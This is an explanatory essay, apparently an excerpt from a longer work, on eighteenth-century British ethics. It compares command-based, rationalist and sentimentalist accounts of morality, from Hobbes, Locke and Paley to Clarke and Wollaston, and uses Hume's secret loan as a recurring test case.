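# Reason, Feeling, Authority and Association in Eighteenth-Century British Ethics

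## What the British moralists disagreed about

Between about 1700 and 1790, philosophers and clergymen in Britain argued over where the difference between right and wrong comes from. Some traced it to the command of a superior, whether God or the civil ruler, who rewards obedience and punishes disobedience. Others held that the intellect perceives the difference, much as it perceives that two quantities are equal. Their opponents said it comes from feeling, either from a special "moral sense" or from sympathy, the ordinary capacity to share what other people feel. Several writers also proposed that experience builds moral feelings out of simpler pleasures and pains.

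Much of the argument began as a reply to Thomas Hobbes, who had made the laws of the civil ruler the standard of right and wrong, and to the satirist Bernard Mandeville, who had called virtue the offspring of flattery and pride. L. A. Selby-Bigge, in the introduction to his anthology *British Moralists* (1897), describes a good deal of the century's moral philosophy as a revolt against egoism, the view that every motive is ultimately a desire for one's own good. By his account, the moralists started from what an ordinary person means by right and wrong, collected judgements of that kind, looked for a theory that would explain them, and tested it on an everyday example, writing so that anyone could follow and object.

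Michael Gill (2006) argues that British moralists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries gradually came to treat morality as part of human nature rather than as something separate from it. His account fits the winning side better than it fits the moralists as a whole. After David Hume had argued that morality rests on feeling, Richard Price and Thomas Reid still defended moral truths that hold whatever people feel.

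### Smith's two questions

Adam Smith, who taught moral philosophy at Glasgow before he wrote on economics, ended *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) with a survey of earlier moral systems, organized around two questions. The first is what virtue consists in, or which temper and conduct deserve praise. The second is which power of the mind leads us to approve of that character, whatever it turns out to be, and to call one way of acting right and another wrong.

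Smith argued that there were only three possible accounts of what virtue is. Either any of our affections can be virtuous when properly governed, or only some can, and affections are either selfish or benevolent. Virtue is therefore the proper government of all the affections, the sensible pursuit of one's own happiness, or the desire for other people's good for their own sake. Smith called these propriety, prudence and benevolence. He put Plato, Aristotle and the Stoic Zeno under propriety. Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman who said that virtue is acting suitably to the relations we stand in, belongs there too. Francis Hutcheson, who held the Glasgow chair from 1730, was the great modern advocate of benevolence.

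Smith again counted three explanations of moral approval: self-love, reason and sentiment. If approval comes from self-love, we praise virtue because we see that it tends to benefit us. If it comes from reason, we tell fit actions from unfit ones with the same faculty that tells true from false. If it comes from sentiment, we make that distinction because the sight of certain actions and motives pleases or disgusts us. Smith then divided the believers in sentiment into those who posited a new power of perception, the moral sense, and those who thought that sympathy, a power everyone already recognized, could explain approval. His own theory belongs to the second group.

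What virtue is and how we know it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. We cannot infer a writer's answer to one from his answer to the other. Smith's survey lists both Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century Cambridge divine, and Hutcheson among those who placed virtue in benevolence, but they disagreed about how we know that benevolence is good. Cudworth was one of those who, Smith says, derived the notion of right and wrong from reason. Hutcheson denied that any operation of reason could yield it and posited the moral sense instead. Clarke, by contrast, agreed with Cudworth that reason distinguishes right from wrong but disagreed with him about what virtue is.

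Smith said that what we take virtue to be affects what we do, but that the question of which power of the mind makes us approve of it is "a mere matter of philosophical curiosity". That looks too strong, given his own account of Hobbes. Smith explains that if we approve of whatever preserves society, and society depends on obedience to the magistrate, then we ought always to applaud obedience and blame all rebellion. He adds that Hobbes meant to bring people's consciences under the civil power and out of the hands of the clergy, so this theory of the source of approval was meant to affect whether people obeyed the king.

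### The vocabulary

Several of the words in this dispute have since changed meaning. *Reason* meant, in Smith's phrase, the faculty by which we distinguish truth from falsehood. Everyone agreed that it covered proof in geometry and working out how to get something one already wants. Smith stressed that it also covered induction, the drawing of general rules from many particular cases. The moralists disagreed about whether reason could also see, without help from any feeling, that an action suits its circumstances. So two writers who disagreed about whether morality comes from reason might partly have been using the word differently. Smith suspected that by 1759 little remained of the quarrel beyond this difference in usage, because he thought Hutcheson had already shown which part of moral judgement belongs to reason and which to feeling. Reid still found much to dispute when he published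 almost thirty years later.

The word *passion* covered feelings such as anger, gratitude, grief, love and resentment, whether or not they were violent, along with the desires that move people to act. Hutcheson often wrote of "affections" instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scottish Philosophy in the 18th Century*, he warned against letting an affection grow too passionate, because it could then block others that deserve priority.

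An *idea* was whatever a person has before the mind in perceiving or thinking: a colour, a triangle, the thought of someone's anger. (Hume narrowed the term to the fainter copies that earlier experiences leave behind.) John Locke had taught that all our simple ideas come either through the outward senses or through reflection, the mind's notice of its own workings. This doctrine explains why the moralists kept asking about "powers" and "faculties". If every simple idea has to enter by some channel, and right and wrong are among our ideas, it makes sense to ask which channel they came in by. To readers of Locke, Hutcheson's proposal of an extra sense was a natural kind of answer, though it sounds odd now.

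*Approbation* means approval. Smith noted that philosophers had only recently reserved it for the moral kind, and that in ordinary English people approve of the form of a building or the flavour of a dish. He used this against Hutcheson, arguing that if nature had given us one special feeling to govern all the others, it was strange that no language had a name for it. *Sentiment* is the vaguest of these words. As Jonathan Bennett notes in his edition of Smith, it could then mean anything from a feeling to an opinion. An author who writes of "moral sentiments" is therefore not necessarily claiming that morality is a matter of feeling.

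### Why anyone is obliged

The question of *obligation*, or what makes an action binding on a person, divided the writers at least as deeply as the two questions Smith picked out. People who agree about what virtue is and how we come to approve of it can still ask why they have to practise it.

In his textbook *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), the clergyman William Paley asks why he is obliged to keep his word and lists six replies then in circulation: because it is right; because it agrees with the fitness of things; because it conforms to reason and nature; because it conforms to truth; because it promotes the public good; because God requires it. He thinks they all amount to the same thing, since by "fitness" people mean fitness to produce happiness, reason is how we discover what produces happiness, and God wills it. This, he says, is why moralists who start from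 different principles mostly recommend the same conduct. But he also thinks all six replies are incomplete, because the questioner can still ask why he is obliged to do what is right, or to obey God.

Paley defines a man as obliged when "a violent motive, resulting from the command of another" urges him to act. A man offered a reward for catching a thief may feel tempted, but he would not say that he was obliged. If a magistrate ordered him to do it, he would say so, even if he stood to lose less by refusing the order than by passing up the reward. Paley concludes from this definition that nothing can oblige us unless we stand to gain or lose by it.

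A follower of Clarke would reject nearly all of this, starting with the claim that the six answers coincide. Selby-Bigge observes that the defenders of reason insisted that making people happy is fitting, prior to any fact about what God or anyone else wants. For them, a person who sees that an action is right already has all the reason he needs to do it, and what he will get for it is a different question. Selby-Bigge also notes that Hutcheson and his followers put little stress on obligation. So the moralists disagreed partly over whether "why should I do what is right?" is a real question. Paley thinks it is, and that only a reward or a punishment can settle it.

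### The writers and their dates

Sorted by the source each gave for moral distinctions, the main writers and works are these:

| Source of moral distinctions | Writers and works |
|---|---|
| Law backed by reward and punishment, or the contrivance of politicians | Thomas Hobbes, *Leviathan* (1651); John Locke, *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690); Bernard Mandeville, *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) |
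| Reason or the understanding | Samuel Clarke, *A Discourse concerning the Unchangeable Obligations of Natural Religion* (1706); William Wollaston, *The Religion of Nature Delineated* (1722); John Balguy, *The Foundation of Moral Goodness* (1728–9); Ralph Cudworth, *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality* (posthumous, 1731); Richard Price, *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758); Thomas Reid, *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) |
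| A moral sense | The Earl of Shaftesbury, *An Inquiry concerning Virtue* (1699); Francis Hutcheson, *An Inquiry into the Original of our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) and *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728) |
| Conscience, with its nature left open | Joseph Butler, *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) |
| Sympathy | David Hume, *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Book III (1740); Adam Smith, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) |
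| God's will as the rule, with associations formed by experience explaining our feelings of approval | John Gay, *Preliminary Dissertation* (1731); William Paley, *Principles* (1785) |
| Associations formed by experience | David Hartley, *Observations on Man* (1749) |

Historians now usually call the believers in reason "rationalists" and the believers in feeling "sentimentalists". These labels came after the debate, and in 1897 Selby-Bigge was still writing of an "intellectual" and a "sentimental" school. Gill (2007), in *Moral rationalism vs. Moral sentimentalism*, counts Cudworth, Clarke and Balguy as rationalists and Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Hume as sentimentalists. He points out that the rationalists liked to compare morality with mathematics, while the sentimentalists liked to compare it with beauty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) explains,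 a sentimentalist in philosophy today may be making a claim about moral thoughts, moral facts or how we get moral knowledge, and the eighteenth-century writers did not always distinguish these claims.

The labels are useful, but they fit some moralists badly, most clearly Butler. Selby-Bigge prints him as one of the three principal writers of the sentimental school, yet says in his introduction that Butler thought it mattered little whether the moral faculty belongs to the understanding, the heart or both.

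Smith is hard to classify for another reason. He held that our first perceptions of right and wrong must come from feeling, because reason cannot make anything pleasing for its own sake. But he also held that reason draws general rules from those perceptions, and that most of our moral judgements would be very unsteady without these rules, since feelings vary with health and mood. He counts as a sentimentalist only because of how the terms are defined. A rationalist in Gill's sense derives morality from reason alone, while a sentimentalist need only derive it partly from feeling, so every mixed view counts as sentimentalist.

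Even the narrower label "moral sense" is hard to apply. Hume used the expression, but Dawn Partridge (1992) argues in a thesis on its history that he kept only the appearance of the theory and supplied arguments that could seriously damage it. Gay and Paley fit neither school, since they held that the rule of right is God's will and that we discover it by asking what makes people happy. The two schools looked much closer when they judged particular cases. Selby-Bigge sees much ground for Jeremy Bentham's complaint that both then judged actions by the happiness they produce.

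### The borrowed money

In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue*, a section from the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume presents a case that challenges every one of these accounts. He imagines that someone has lent him money on condition that he return it in a few days. When the time is up, the lender asks for it back, and Hume asks what reason or motive he has to repay it.

Hume grants that a regard for justice and a hatred of knavery will satisfy anyone with a civilised upbringing as the borrower's reason to repay, but he thinks it is circular to offer them as the original motive to honesty. He therefore considers other motives and finds that each fails in some cases. If the borrower repays out of concern for his own interest or reputation, he has no reason to repay whenever that concern lapses. Kindness to the lender may give him no reason to repay if the lender is his enemy,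 a miser with no use for the money, or a debauchee whom it would only harm, or if the borrower badly needs it for his own family.

Hume argues that concern for the public good does not explain the duty to repay a loan, though it looks more promising because dishonesty sets a bad example. He imagines a secret loan whose lender needs the repayment kept secret too, because he wants to conceal his riches. If the borrower keeps the money, nobody will hear of it and follow his example, so his choice no longer affects the public. Yet Hume supposes that no moralist will say the duty has ended. He adds, sensibly, that people who pay their debts seldom think about the public interest.

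The secret loan is the harder test, and stipulating that nobody would find out if the borrower kept the money makes it harder still. In Hume's version the lender would know, but a man hiding his wealth can hardly go to court or complain to the neighbours, so the borrower can expect to lose nothing by keeping the money.

Almost every writer in the table would say that he should pay. They disagree about what makes this true, which part of the mind he knows it by, and what binds him when no other person can punish him. Secrecy removes human rewards and penalties but not divine ones, and he still borrowed the money and promised to return it.

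## Morality as law backed by reward and punishment

One account traces right and wrong to a superior's command. The superior wills that people act in a certain way, lets them know it, and attaches a reward or punishment, called the *sanction*. Since people want to be happy, the sanction gives them a motive to obey. On this account, an obligation is a motive of this kind that comes from a command. A person judges an action by comparing it with the superior's rule. Historians call the religious version, in which God is the superior, theological voluntarism.

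Hobbes gave the account its most notorious form. He argued in *Leviathan* that without a common power to keep people in awe there is no law, and that without law nothing is unjust. He recognized laws of nature, such as that people should keep their covenants, but he considered them conclusions about how to stay alive. He said they are properly laws only if we regard God as commanding them.

### Locke's three laws

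In *Of Other Relations*, a chapter of his *Essay*, Locke defines good and evil in general as pleasure and pain, or whatever causes them. A voluntary action is morally good if it agrees with a law whose maker has the will and the power to reward obedience with pleasure, and morally evil if it breaks such a law and so incurs pain. Locke argues that the lawmaker must add the reward or punishment himself. A hangover doesn't count as a punishment for drunkenness, because it would follow whether or not anyone had forbidden drinking. If the natural effects of an action were enough to guide people, nobody would need a law about it.

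He thinks that people in fact judge actions by three laws, and he uses duelling to show how the verdicts can differ:

| Law | Who makes it | What enforces it | What people call the action | A duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine | God | Happiness or misery in another life | A duty or a sin | A sin |
| Civil | The commonwealth | Loss of life, liberty or goods | Innocent or criminal | Under some governments, a capital crime |
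| Opinion or reputation | The people one lives among | Praise and blame | A virtue or a vice | In some countries, valour and virtue |

The facts of the duel are the same in every row. One man challenges another and they fight. The moral description depends on the rule someone compares those facts with. Locke warns that ordinary words tend to hide this, because one name often covers both the action and the verdict. Secretly taking a madman's sword to stop him hurting someone is, by Locke's definition, stealing. People who hear the word are likely to condemn the action, though it breaks no law of God.

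The law of opinion is the surprising one on Locke's list, and he expected readers to object that private people have no authority to make laws. He answers by describing how well this law works. When people formed states, they gave up using force against one another but kept the power to think well or ill of their neighbours. He says most people either seldom think seriously about God's penalties or plan to make their peace with him later, and they hope the magistrate won't catch them. But hardly one person in ten thousand can bear the constant dislike of "his own club". This is good psychology, but it doesn't quite meet the objection, because it explains how strongly private people can make others want to comply without explaining what entitles them to make law.

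Locke thought that only divine law, not reputation, settles what is really right. He expected the two to usually agree, because people praise whatever benefits them and nothing benefits mankind so much as obedience to God's laws, though duelling shows that they sometimes differ.

### Mandeville's lawgivers

In "An Enquiry into the Origin of Moral Virtue", an essay in the 1714 *Fable of the Bees*, Mandeville tried to explain virtue by the desire for praise, without a divine lawgiver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, he argued that skilful politicians use pride and shame to get people to behave in socially desirable ways.

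Mandeville begins with a selfish, headstrong and cunning animal that force alone cannot make governable. Lawgivers want this animal to put the public interest ahead of its appetites, but it won't do so without compensation. They don't have enough real rewards for every act of self-denial, so they look for an imaginary one that costs nothing, and they find that nobody can resist praise. They tell people that reason raises them far above the beasts, and that it is therefore shameful to give in to appetites they share with beasts. They then divide mankind into two classes, one that grovels after pleasure and one that masters its passions for the public good.

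In Mandeville's account, everyone wants to belong to the better class. The proudest restrain themselves, while the rest hide their failures and praise self-denial just as loudly. Even the worst people join in, because they benefit from other people's restraint and face fewer rivals for what they want. Eventually they all agree to call it vice to gratify an appetite in ways that might harm the public, and virtue to act against natural impulse in order to benefit others or conquer one's own passions. Mandeville adds that the ambitious gained most from the scheme, because it let them govern large numbers of people easily.

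Mandeville gives the example of a nurse who lavishly praises a small girl's clumsy curtsy. The girl's older sister Molly, who curtsies much better, is indignant until someone whispers that the praise is only to please the baby. Then she joins in, proud to know the secret. Mandeville thought moralists use the same kind of flattery on adults.

Douglass, who has written on Mandeville's philosophy, stresses that pride in Mandeville's theory is directed at other people's opinion of us. This makes secret good deeds hard to explain, and Mandeville deals with them badly. He says that a person who does good in silence still enjoys thinking about his own worth, and that this pleasure is as sure a sign of pride as trembling is of fear. But someone can be pleased at having helped even if that pleasure wasn't the motive. If the pleasure always proves pride, no secret kindness could count against the theory.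 Hume later objected that politicians could not have taught people to use words like "honourable" and "shameful" if those people had no feelings for the words to express. Praise can strengthen a response that people already have, but it's hard to see how it could create one.

Mandeville said only that this was, or at least might have been, how people became civilized, and he limited the claim to those ignorant of the true God.

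### How Berkeley works out what God commands

Believers in a divine law had to explain how people discover what it requires. George Berkeley's *Passive Obedience* (1712) answers this question by reasoning about God's purposes. Berkeley, then a fellow of Trinity College, Dublin, developed the work from three talks he gave in the college chapel to persuade students that subjects may never rebel against the supreme civil power. Because his opponents read scripture differently, he promised to argue from reason alone.

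Berkeley starts with self-love. Everyone seeks his own happiness, and nothing on earth matters much in comparison with eternity. God alone can make us happy or miserable for ever, so a reasonable person will take God's will as his only rule. To learn God's will, we should ask what he aims to bring about through human conduct. God is perfectly good, so his aim must be good, and he lacks nothing, so he isn't aiming at his own benefit. Berkeley assumes that human moral conduct affects no other rational beings, so the aim must be the good of human beings. Before God lays down moral laws, he can't favour some people over others, because only moral goodness could earn his favour, and moral goodness means keeping those laws. His aim is therefore the well-being of all people, in every nation and age.

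Berkeley sees two ways God might promote general well-being. He could tell each person to do, on every occasion, whatever seems best for the public, or he could lay down fixed rules that would promote general well-being if everyone kept them. Berkeley rejects case-by-case judgement for two reasons. First, nobody can calculate all the effects of a single action, and even if someone could, it would take too long to be useful. Second, nobody could judge anyone else's conduct. A man who commits perjury may have thought it best for the public, and since his rule is "buried in his own Breast", an observer can't tell whether he has kept it or broken it.

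So God must want rules, and Berkeley holds that the prohibitions among them have no exceptions. He says we should consider the public good when working out what the rules are, but must not do so when deciding whether to follow one. He compares the moral law to gravity. If a prince on whom a whole kingdom depended fell from a precipice, God would not suspend gravity to save him, and we shouldn't suspend the moral law in similar emergencies. Allowing an exception whenever the public good seems to require one would in practice leave everyone relying on his own judgement again.

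Berkeley considers the objection that following rules still depends on private judgement, because each person must use his own reason to discover them. He replies that fair-minded people who take a wide view will hardly disagree about general rules, however much they differ over particular occasions. This is difficult to believe, because he wrote the discourse in response to "Men of Parts and Learning" who defended a right of resistance and so disagreed with him about such a rule.

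Berkeley also answers the objection that some people don't feel the horror at rebellion that they feel at other crimes. He says that aversions drilled into us from childhood can hardly be distinguished from natural ones, so neither the presence nor the absence of horror proves whether an action is a sin.

### Paley on virtue, duty and prudence

Paley's textbook adopted much of this structure. Le Mahieu notes in *Paley's Moral Philosophy* (2002) that Cambridge made the book an integral part of its curriculum. Paley defines virtue as doing good to mankind (its subject), in obedience to God's will (its rule), for the sake of everlasting happiness (its motive). Following Gay, he rests obligation on the agent's own happiness. He holds that I must keep my word because God commands it and will reward me after death if I do and punish me if I don't, and he thinks no further question can reasonably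 be asked.

Paley's account seems to turn duty into a kind of prudence, as he recognises. If I distrust a man who owes me money, it is prudent to have a second person guarantee the debt, but no one would call it my duty. If a friend going abroad leaves a box of jewels with me, it would be very odd to call keeping it safe prudent. Yet in both cases, according to Paley, I consider only what I shall gain or lose. He concludes that the only difference is that in matters of duty we also consider what we shall gain or lose in the next world. He admits that anyone who wants a morality independent of an afterlife must find another idea of obligation, unless he can show that virtue is always to our advantage in this life.

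Paley consults scripture to find out what God wants and, where it gives no clear answer, asks whether an action tends to increase general happiness. He compares us to an ambassador who can often guess his sovereign's wishes but would be foolish not to read the written instructions in his pocket. Paley infers from the way we are made that God wishes us to be happy. He argues that teeth exist for chewing, though they sometimes ache, and that no anatomist has ever found an organ whose purpose was to cause pain.

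Paley then says that whatever is expedient is right. An obvious counterexample is killing a rich man who uses his fortune to oppress the whole neighbourhood and whose heir is generous. Berkeley would say that the killing is forbidden even if it does some good. Paley claims that it isn't useful at all, once we count the damage to the rule that only public authority may put people to death for their crimes. He argues that you can't permit one action and forbid another without showing a difference between them, so permitting this killing means permitting anyone to kill a neighbour he thinks better dead. This is a good argument against publicly permitting such killings. It's less clear that a single undetected killing brings about the harm that a general permission would, and Paley has to return to the question of secrecy.

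### Why obey the lawgiver?

Cudworth attacked the command account with a dilemma. Suppose a ruler makes a law that people must obey him. If they already had a duty to obey him, the law adds nothing. If they had no such duty, they have no duty to obey this law either. So the duty to obey a lawgiver can't come from his own command, and anyone who explains all duty by commands has assumed a duty he can't explain.

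Paley's definition of obligation lets a command with a large enough sanction oblige us without any earlier duty. But a robber who demands a traveller's purse at gunpoint also supplies a violent motive by a command. We say that the traveller was obliged to hand it over, though nobody thinks he would have done wrong by running away. Paley could reply that God threatens and promises far more than any robber, but then God's authority differs from the robber's only in scale.

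Locke and Berkeley evidently wanted more than that. Locke says that God has a *right* to give us rules because we are his creatures, and he mentions God's goodness and wisdom before his power. Berkeley says that we are bound to obey our maker by duty no less than by interest. Neither derives this right from a command, so both have granted Cudworth's main point. This undermines their position only if they claimed that commands explain *all* obligation. A voluntarist could accept that reason reveals one duty, to obey God, and still hold that every other duty comes from God's will.

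### Calling God's laws good

Hutcheson's complaint was about language. People praise God's laws as good and just. If goodness and justice consist in conforming to God's will, he argued, that praise says only that God wills what he wills. (He also doubted that we approve of things because they serve our interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments* gives one of his examples: we approve of kind people in distant history who can do nothing for us.)

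Hutcheson objected that if "good" means conforming to God's law, then "God's laws are good" is a tautology. The voluntarists had a better answer than his wording suggests. Locke had separated natural good, which is pleasure or its cause, from moral good, which is conformity to a law. "God's laws are good" can therefore mean that they make people happy, which is not a tautology. Paley devoted a chapter to evidence for a very similar claim.

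But the answer works only for *good* in the sense of *beneficial*. If right means only conformity to the rule we go by, as Paley says, he can't also praise God for choosing the right rule. His argument for divine benevolence begins by considering that God might have wished our misery, or not cared. If the evidence had pointed to misery, then by Paley's definitions people would have been obliged to make one another miserable, provided that God commanded it and would reward them for it. Catharine Cockburn, who wrote in defence of Clarke, rejected any voluntarism that would let God change what is good or evil by arbitrary acts of will, according to Boeker's study of her moral philosophy. A voluntarist who replies that God would never command cruelty because God sees that it is wrong has made its wrongness prior to the command.

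### Obedience for the sake of reward

Shaftesbury thought the account got virtue wrong. He wrote that someone who behaves well only because he hopes for heaven or fears hell has no more goodness in him than a chained tiger has gentleness. Punishment may control what such a person does without changing what he cares about. Shaftesbury allowed that rewards and punishments are useful in bringing up children and in steadying people whose better feelings are under strain.

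Paley's remarks on habit contain a reply to Shaftesbury. A man can perform many virtuous acts without thinking of God, mankind or heaven at the time, just as the best old servants work without constantly thinking of their master's interest. Such a man is much more attractive than the calculator Shaftesbury attacked. But Paley places the servant's merit in the earlier years, when he consciously acted from that motive. For the virtuous man, the corresponding motives include the hope of everlasting happiness. The credit for his unthinking honesty therefore belongs to the time when he was honest for the reward, and Shaftesbury thought such conduct deserved no credit.

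William Warburton, a clergyman and later a bishop, offered a compromise in *The Divine Legation of Moses* (1738). The essay *Warburton and the Golden Chain* (2006) explains that he recognized three principles of morality, namely a moral sense, reason's perception of essential differences between actions, and the will of a superior. He thought the moral sense moves people of refined feeling and reason moves the speculative, while most of mankind needs authority. Warburton saw providence in this arrangement, and accused moralists of untwisting the "threefold cord" so that each could promote his favourite principle.

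However, he didn't treat the strands as equals. He held that feeling and reason may show us which actions are right and even attract us to them, but that only a superior's will can *oblige* us. He argued that obligation requires someone who obliges, and that this must be a different person from the one obliged, since a man can't bind himself.

This gives Warburton a good answer to Hutcheson, because on Warburton's view we can recognize that God's laws are good without relying on the fact that they are God's. It also weakens Shaftesbury's complaint, since a person can love virtue and be under orders at the same time. It is a much weaker answer to Cudworth. If we can perceive by reason that a creature ought to obey its maker, we have found an obligation that doesn't depend on a command. If we can't, nothing gives the command its authority. The claim that someone else must oblige us also doesn't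 imply that this person must be a superior. A lender, for example, seems able to hold me to my promise to repay him without being my superior.

### The secret debt

Hobbes argued that people who break covenants when it suits them are relying on other people's mistakes, and that a sensible man won't risk his safety on that. This argument is much weaker in Hume's case of the secret loan, where the lender would harm his own interests by exposing the borrower.

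On Locke's account, keeping the money is still a sin, it breaks the civil law even if no one sues, and the borrower's neighbours would call it a vice if they knew. But neither the magistrate nor the neighbours will act, so only God's sanction remains. Mandeville's borrower may repay for the pleasure of admiring himself, but this gives no reason to a man who knows the secret, like Molly, and no longer cares to be flattered.

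Berkeley would tell the borrower to ignore whether the lender is a miser or a debauchee, since the rule of justice doesn't depend on the good it does in a particular instance. This raises a small difficulty, because Berkeley makes only prohibitions absolute. He does so because a person can obey all of them at once by doing nothing, but a borrower who does nothing doesn't repay the loan. The rule therefore has to forbid withholding what belongs to someone else, so that failing to pay breaks it.

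Paley argues that a man who thinks secrecy excuses him is proposing a general rule that anything is permissible if nobody finds out, which Paley calls the least tolerable rule of all. The borrower might answer that he isn't proposing a rule to anyone. Paley also replies that the secret won't last, because at the Last Judgment God will bring the most hidden actions to light and reward or punish them. For a believer, that settles what it would be wise to do. A borrower who expects no judgment has, by Paley's definition, no obligation to repay, and Warburton held that an atheist, as such, could never come to know morality in this strict sense. Yet Hume supposed that no moralist would release the borrower from his debt, and he set no condition about the man's beliefs.

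## Moral truths perceived by the intellect: Clarke, Wollaston and Balguy

Eighty years before Paley's textbook, Samuel Clarke argued that even a man who expects no Last Judgment is bound to keep his word. Clarke made the argument in eight sermons at St Paul's Cathedral in 1705, part of a series founded by the chemist Robert Boyle. He published them in 1706 as *A discourse concerning the unchangeable obligations of natural religion*, and later editions combine them with his 1704 sermons in *A Discourse Concerning the Being and Attributes of God*. He held that some actions are fit and others unfit, that anyone who thinks about it can see which, and that seeing this obliges a person to act accordingly, regardless of God's commands or personal gain.

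### From the natures of things to obligations

Clarke starts from the fact that things have different natures and therefore stand in relations to one another. God is superior to human beings, for instance, and they depend on him for their existence. Clarke then claims that some ways of behaving suit these relations and others don't. It is fit for creatures to honour a God who made them and who can get nothing from them in return. If an innocent man is in my power, it is fitter for me to save his life than to take it, even if I never promised him anything. Finally, Clarke holds that an intelligent mind sees these fitnesses as clearly as it sees that one number is greater than another, and that it ought to act on what it sees.

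Clarke hardly tries to prove particular fitnesses. He says that someone who denies them is like a man who looks at the sun and denies that there is any light. He argues mainly against people who think nothing is right or wrong until there is a law or an agreement. Hobbes had said that people in a state of nature would sensibly agree to stop killing one another, since otherwise they would all perish. Clarke replies that if this outcome is bad enough to make the agreement reasonable, it was unreasonable for people to destroy one another even before they agreed. He also asks how the agreement could bind anyone unless keeping agreements was already fitting.

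I think the second point is much better than the first. Hobbes can say that each person has a selfish reason to avoid a general slaughter, and so to make the agreement. It doesn't follow that it was ever wrong for one man to kill another. Clarke moves from the general slaughter to the single killing with the words "for the same reason", but the reason isn't obviously the same.

Clarke gives human law a limited role. Keeping faith is good in its own nature, so a law about it only adds a penalty, and no law could make it right to break faith. Laws create new duties only where an action's effect on the public is too small or too obscure for most people to work out. To explain why nations and learned men disagree, Clarke compares right and wrong to red and blue, which a painter can blend so gradually that nobody can say where one stops, though the two colours remain entirely different. He accepts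 that the Spartan law that let boys steal is open to debate, because citizens may hold their property on whatever terms they like, but he thinks no sane person would say the same of a law that let everyone rob and murder.

Clarke holds that a person's strongest obligation comes from his own judgement. Someone who acts against what he sees to be fit must condemn himself, and Clarke thinks this binds him more properly than a lawgiver's authority or threats. He regards punishment as necessary for governing weak creatures, but secondary. Darwall (2023), in *The British Rationalists and Reid*, says that the rationalists were concerned with duty and accountability in a way that the sentimentalists generally were not. Clarke's account of self-condemnation fits that description well.

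Clarke argues that everyone makes these judgements. He says that even a hardened robber and murderer, though sure of escaping punishment, would rather get the same profit without the crime. He adds that people admire just men in ancient history, who can do nothing for them. Hutcheson uses almost the same historical example to argue for a moral sense. The example is evidence against the view that we approve only of what benefits us, but it can't show whether we approve by reason or by feeling.

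### What consistency can do for equity

Clarke divides our duties to other people into equity and benevolence. His rule of equity is that if I judge it reasonable or unreasonable for another person to do something for me, I thereby judge it reasonable or unreasonable for me to do the same for him in a like case. Clarke says that denying this in word or action is like holding that two and three equal five but five does not equal two and three.

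Suppose Anne judges that it would be unreasonable for Ben to cheat her. If they changed places, she would have to judge it unreasonable for her to cheat Ben, unless she could point to a relevant difference between the cases, and being Anne isn't one. Clarke is right so far, and his argument requires only consistency. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, thought such a principle self-evident and called Clarke's rule the Golden Rule "precisely stated". The popular version, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, has the awkward result that a man who wants help with a crime should help other criminals. Clarke avoids this by asking what I judge reasonable instead of what I want. A magistrate would want to go free if he were the prisoner, but that doesn't oblige him to release the prisoner. He should ask what he would have to admit was just,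 in light of reason and the public good, if he were the prisoner.

The example of the magistrate also shows how much Clarke has added to the requirement of consistency. A magistrate who hangs thieves, and agrees that he should hang if he stole, is as consistent as one who fines them. Neither can learn from the rule of equity that the public good matters, or how severe a just punishment is. The rule also leaves open which differences between people are relevant. A master who thinks that his birth entitles him to obedience can sincerely say that he would have owed the same obedience if he had been born a servant. Sidgwick concludes that the principle only puts the burden of proof on someone who treats others in a way he would complain of being treated.

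Anne also had to start by judging that cheating her was unreasonable. A robber who thinks the strong may take whatever they can, and who still thinks so when somebody stronger robs him, is consistent. Clarke doubts that such people exist. He says that men who explain away the difference between right and wrong while they oppress others cry out for justice as soon as someone defrauds them. That is probably true of most of them. But it makes the robber's inconsistency depend on what he believes, whereas five equals two and three whatever anyone believes.

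There is also a gap between judging and acting. A contradiction holds between two claims, but if Anne cheats Ben while admitting that she shouldn't, her beliefs are consistent and it is her action that conflicts with them. Clarke partly concedes this when he says that a person who understands a plain truth can't withhold assent from it but can refuse to do what he sees is right. Even so, Clarke maintains that a deliberate wrongdoer wills things "to be what they are not and cannot be". This is an odd description of Anne, who wants Ben's money and knows that it is his.

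Clarke's rule of benevolence is even harder to defend. He argues that if good things are fit to do, and the greatest good is always the fittest, then every rational creature ought to do all the good it can to others. Sidgwick points out that this could be called a tautology, because Clarke defines good as what is fit and reasonable to do, so the rule would mean only that we ought to do what we ought to do. Sidgwick reads him more generously, as claiming that I should care about another person's welfare no less than about my own similar welfare. That claim isn't a tautology, and Sidgwick found it self-evident, but an egoist can deny it without contradicting himself.

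Clarke takes a second argument for benevolence from Cicero. People naturally love their children, then their relations and friends, and because they can't live comfortably alone, they extend their affection to towns, nations and finally mankind. Since everybody needs help and only mutual goodwill can keep a society together, each person should think of himself as part of one community. I think this argument is more persuasive than the first, but it depends on what human beings are like and has little to do with arithmetic.

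### Wollaston on actions that deny truths

William Wollaston tried to make the comparison with contradiction literal. The encyclopedia article *Wollaston, William (1659–1724)* explains that he reduced good and evil to truth and falsehood, whereas Clarke treated fitness as the basic moral notion. In *The Religion of Nature Delineated* (1722), Wollaston defines a true proposition as one that expresses things as they are, and argues that we can deny one by our actions as well as our words. If one company of soldiers fires on another, it declares the others to be enemies, and the declaration is false if they are friends. A man who promises something and then does the opposite denies that he promised. Wollaston's maxim is that we should "by no act deny anything to be true which is true".

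Wollaston thought that the acts that matter in morals have a natural meaning which no agreement could reverse, unlike gestures such as nodding, which mean something only by custom. If he was right, he had closed the gap between judging and acting, because when Anne cheats Ben she *asserts*, falsely, that Ben's money is hers.

Hutcheson attacked the idea that virtue consists in conformity to truth. Boeker (2022), in *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense*, reports his argument that "robbery disturbs society" is just as true as "the preservation of property tends to the happiness of society". Both sentences conform to the facts, so conformity can't be what makes preserving property better than robbery. Wollaston could reply that he meant what the robber asserts by robbing, not sentences that describe robbery.

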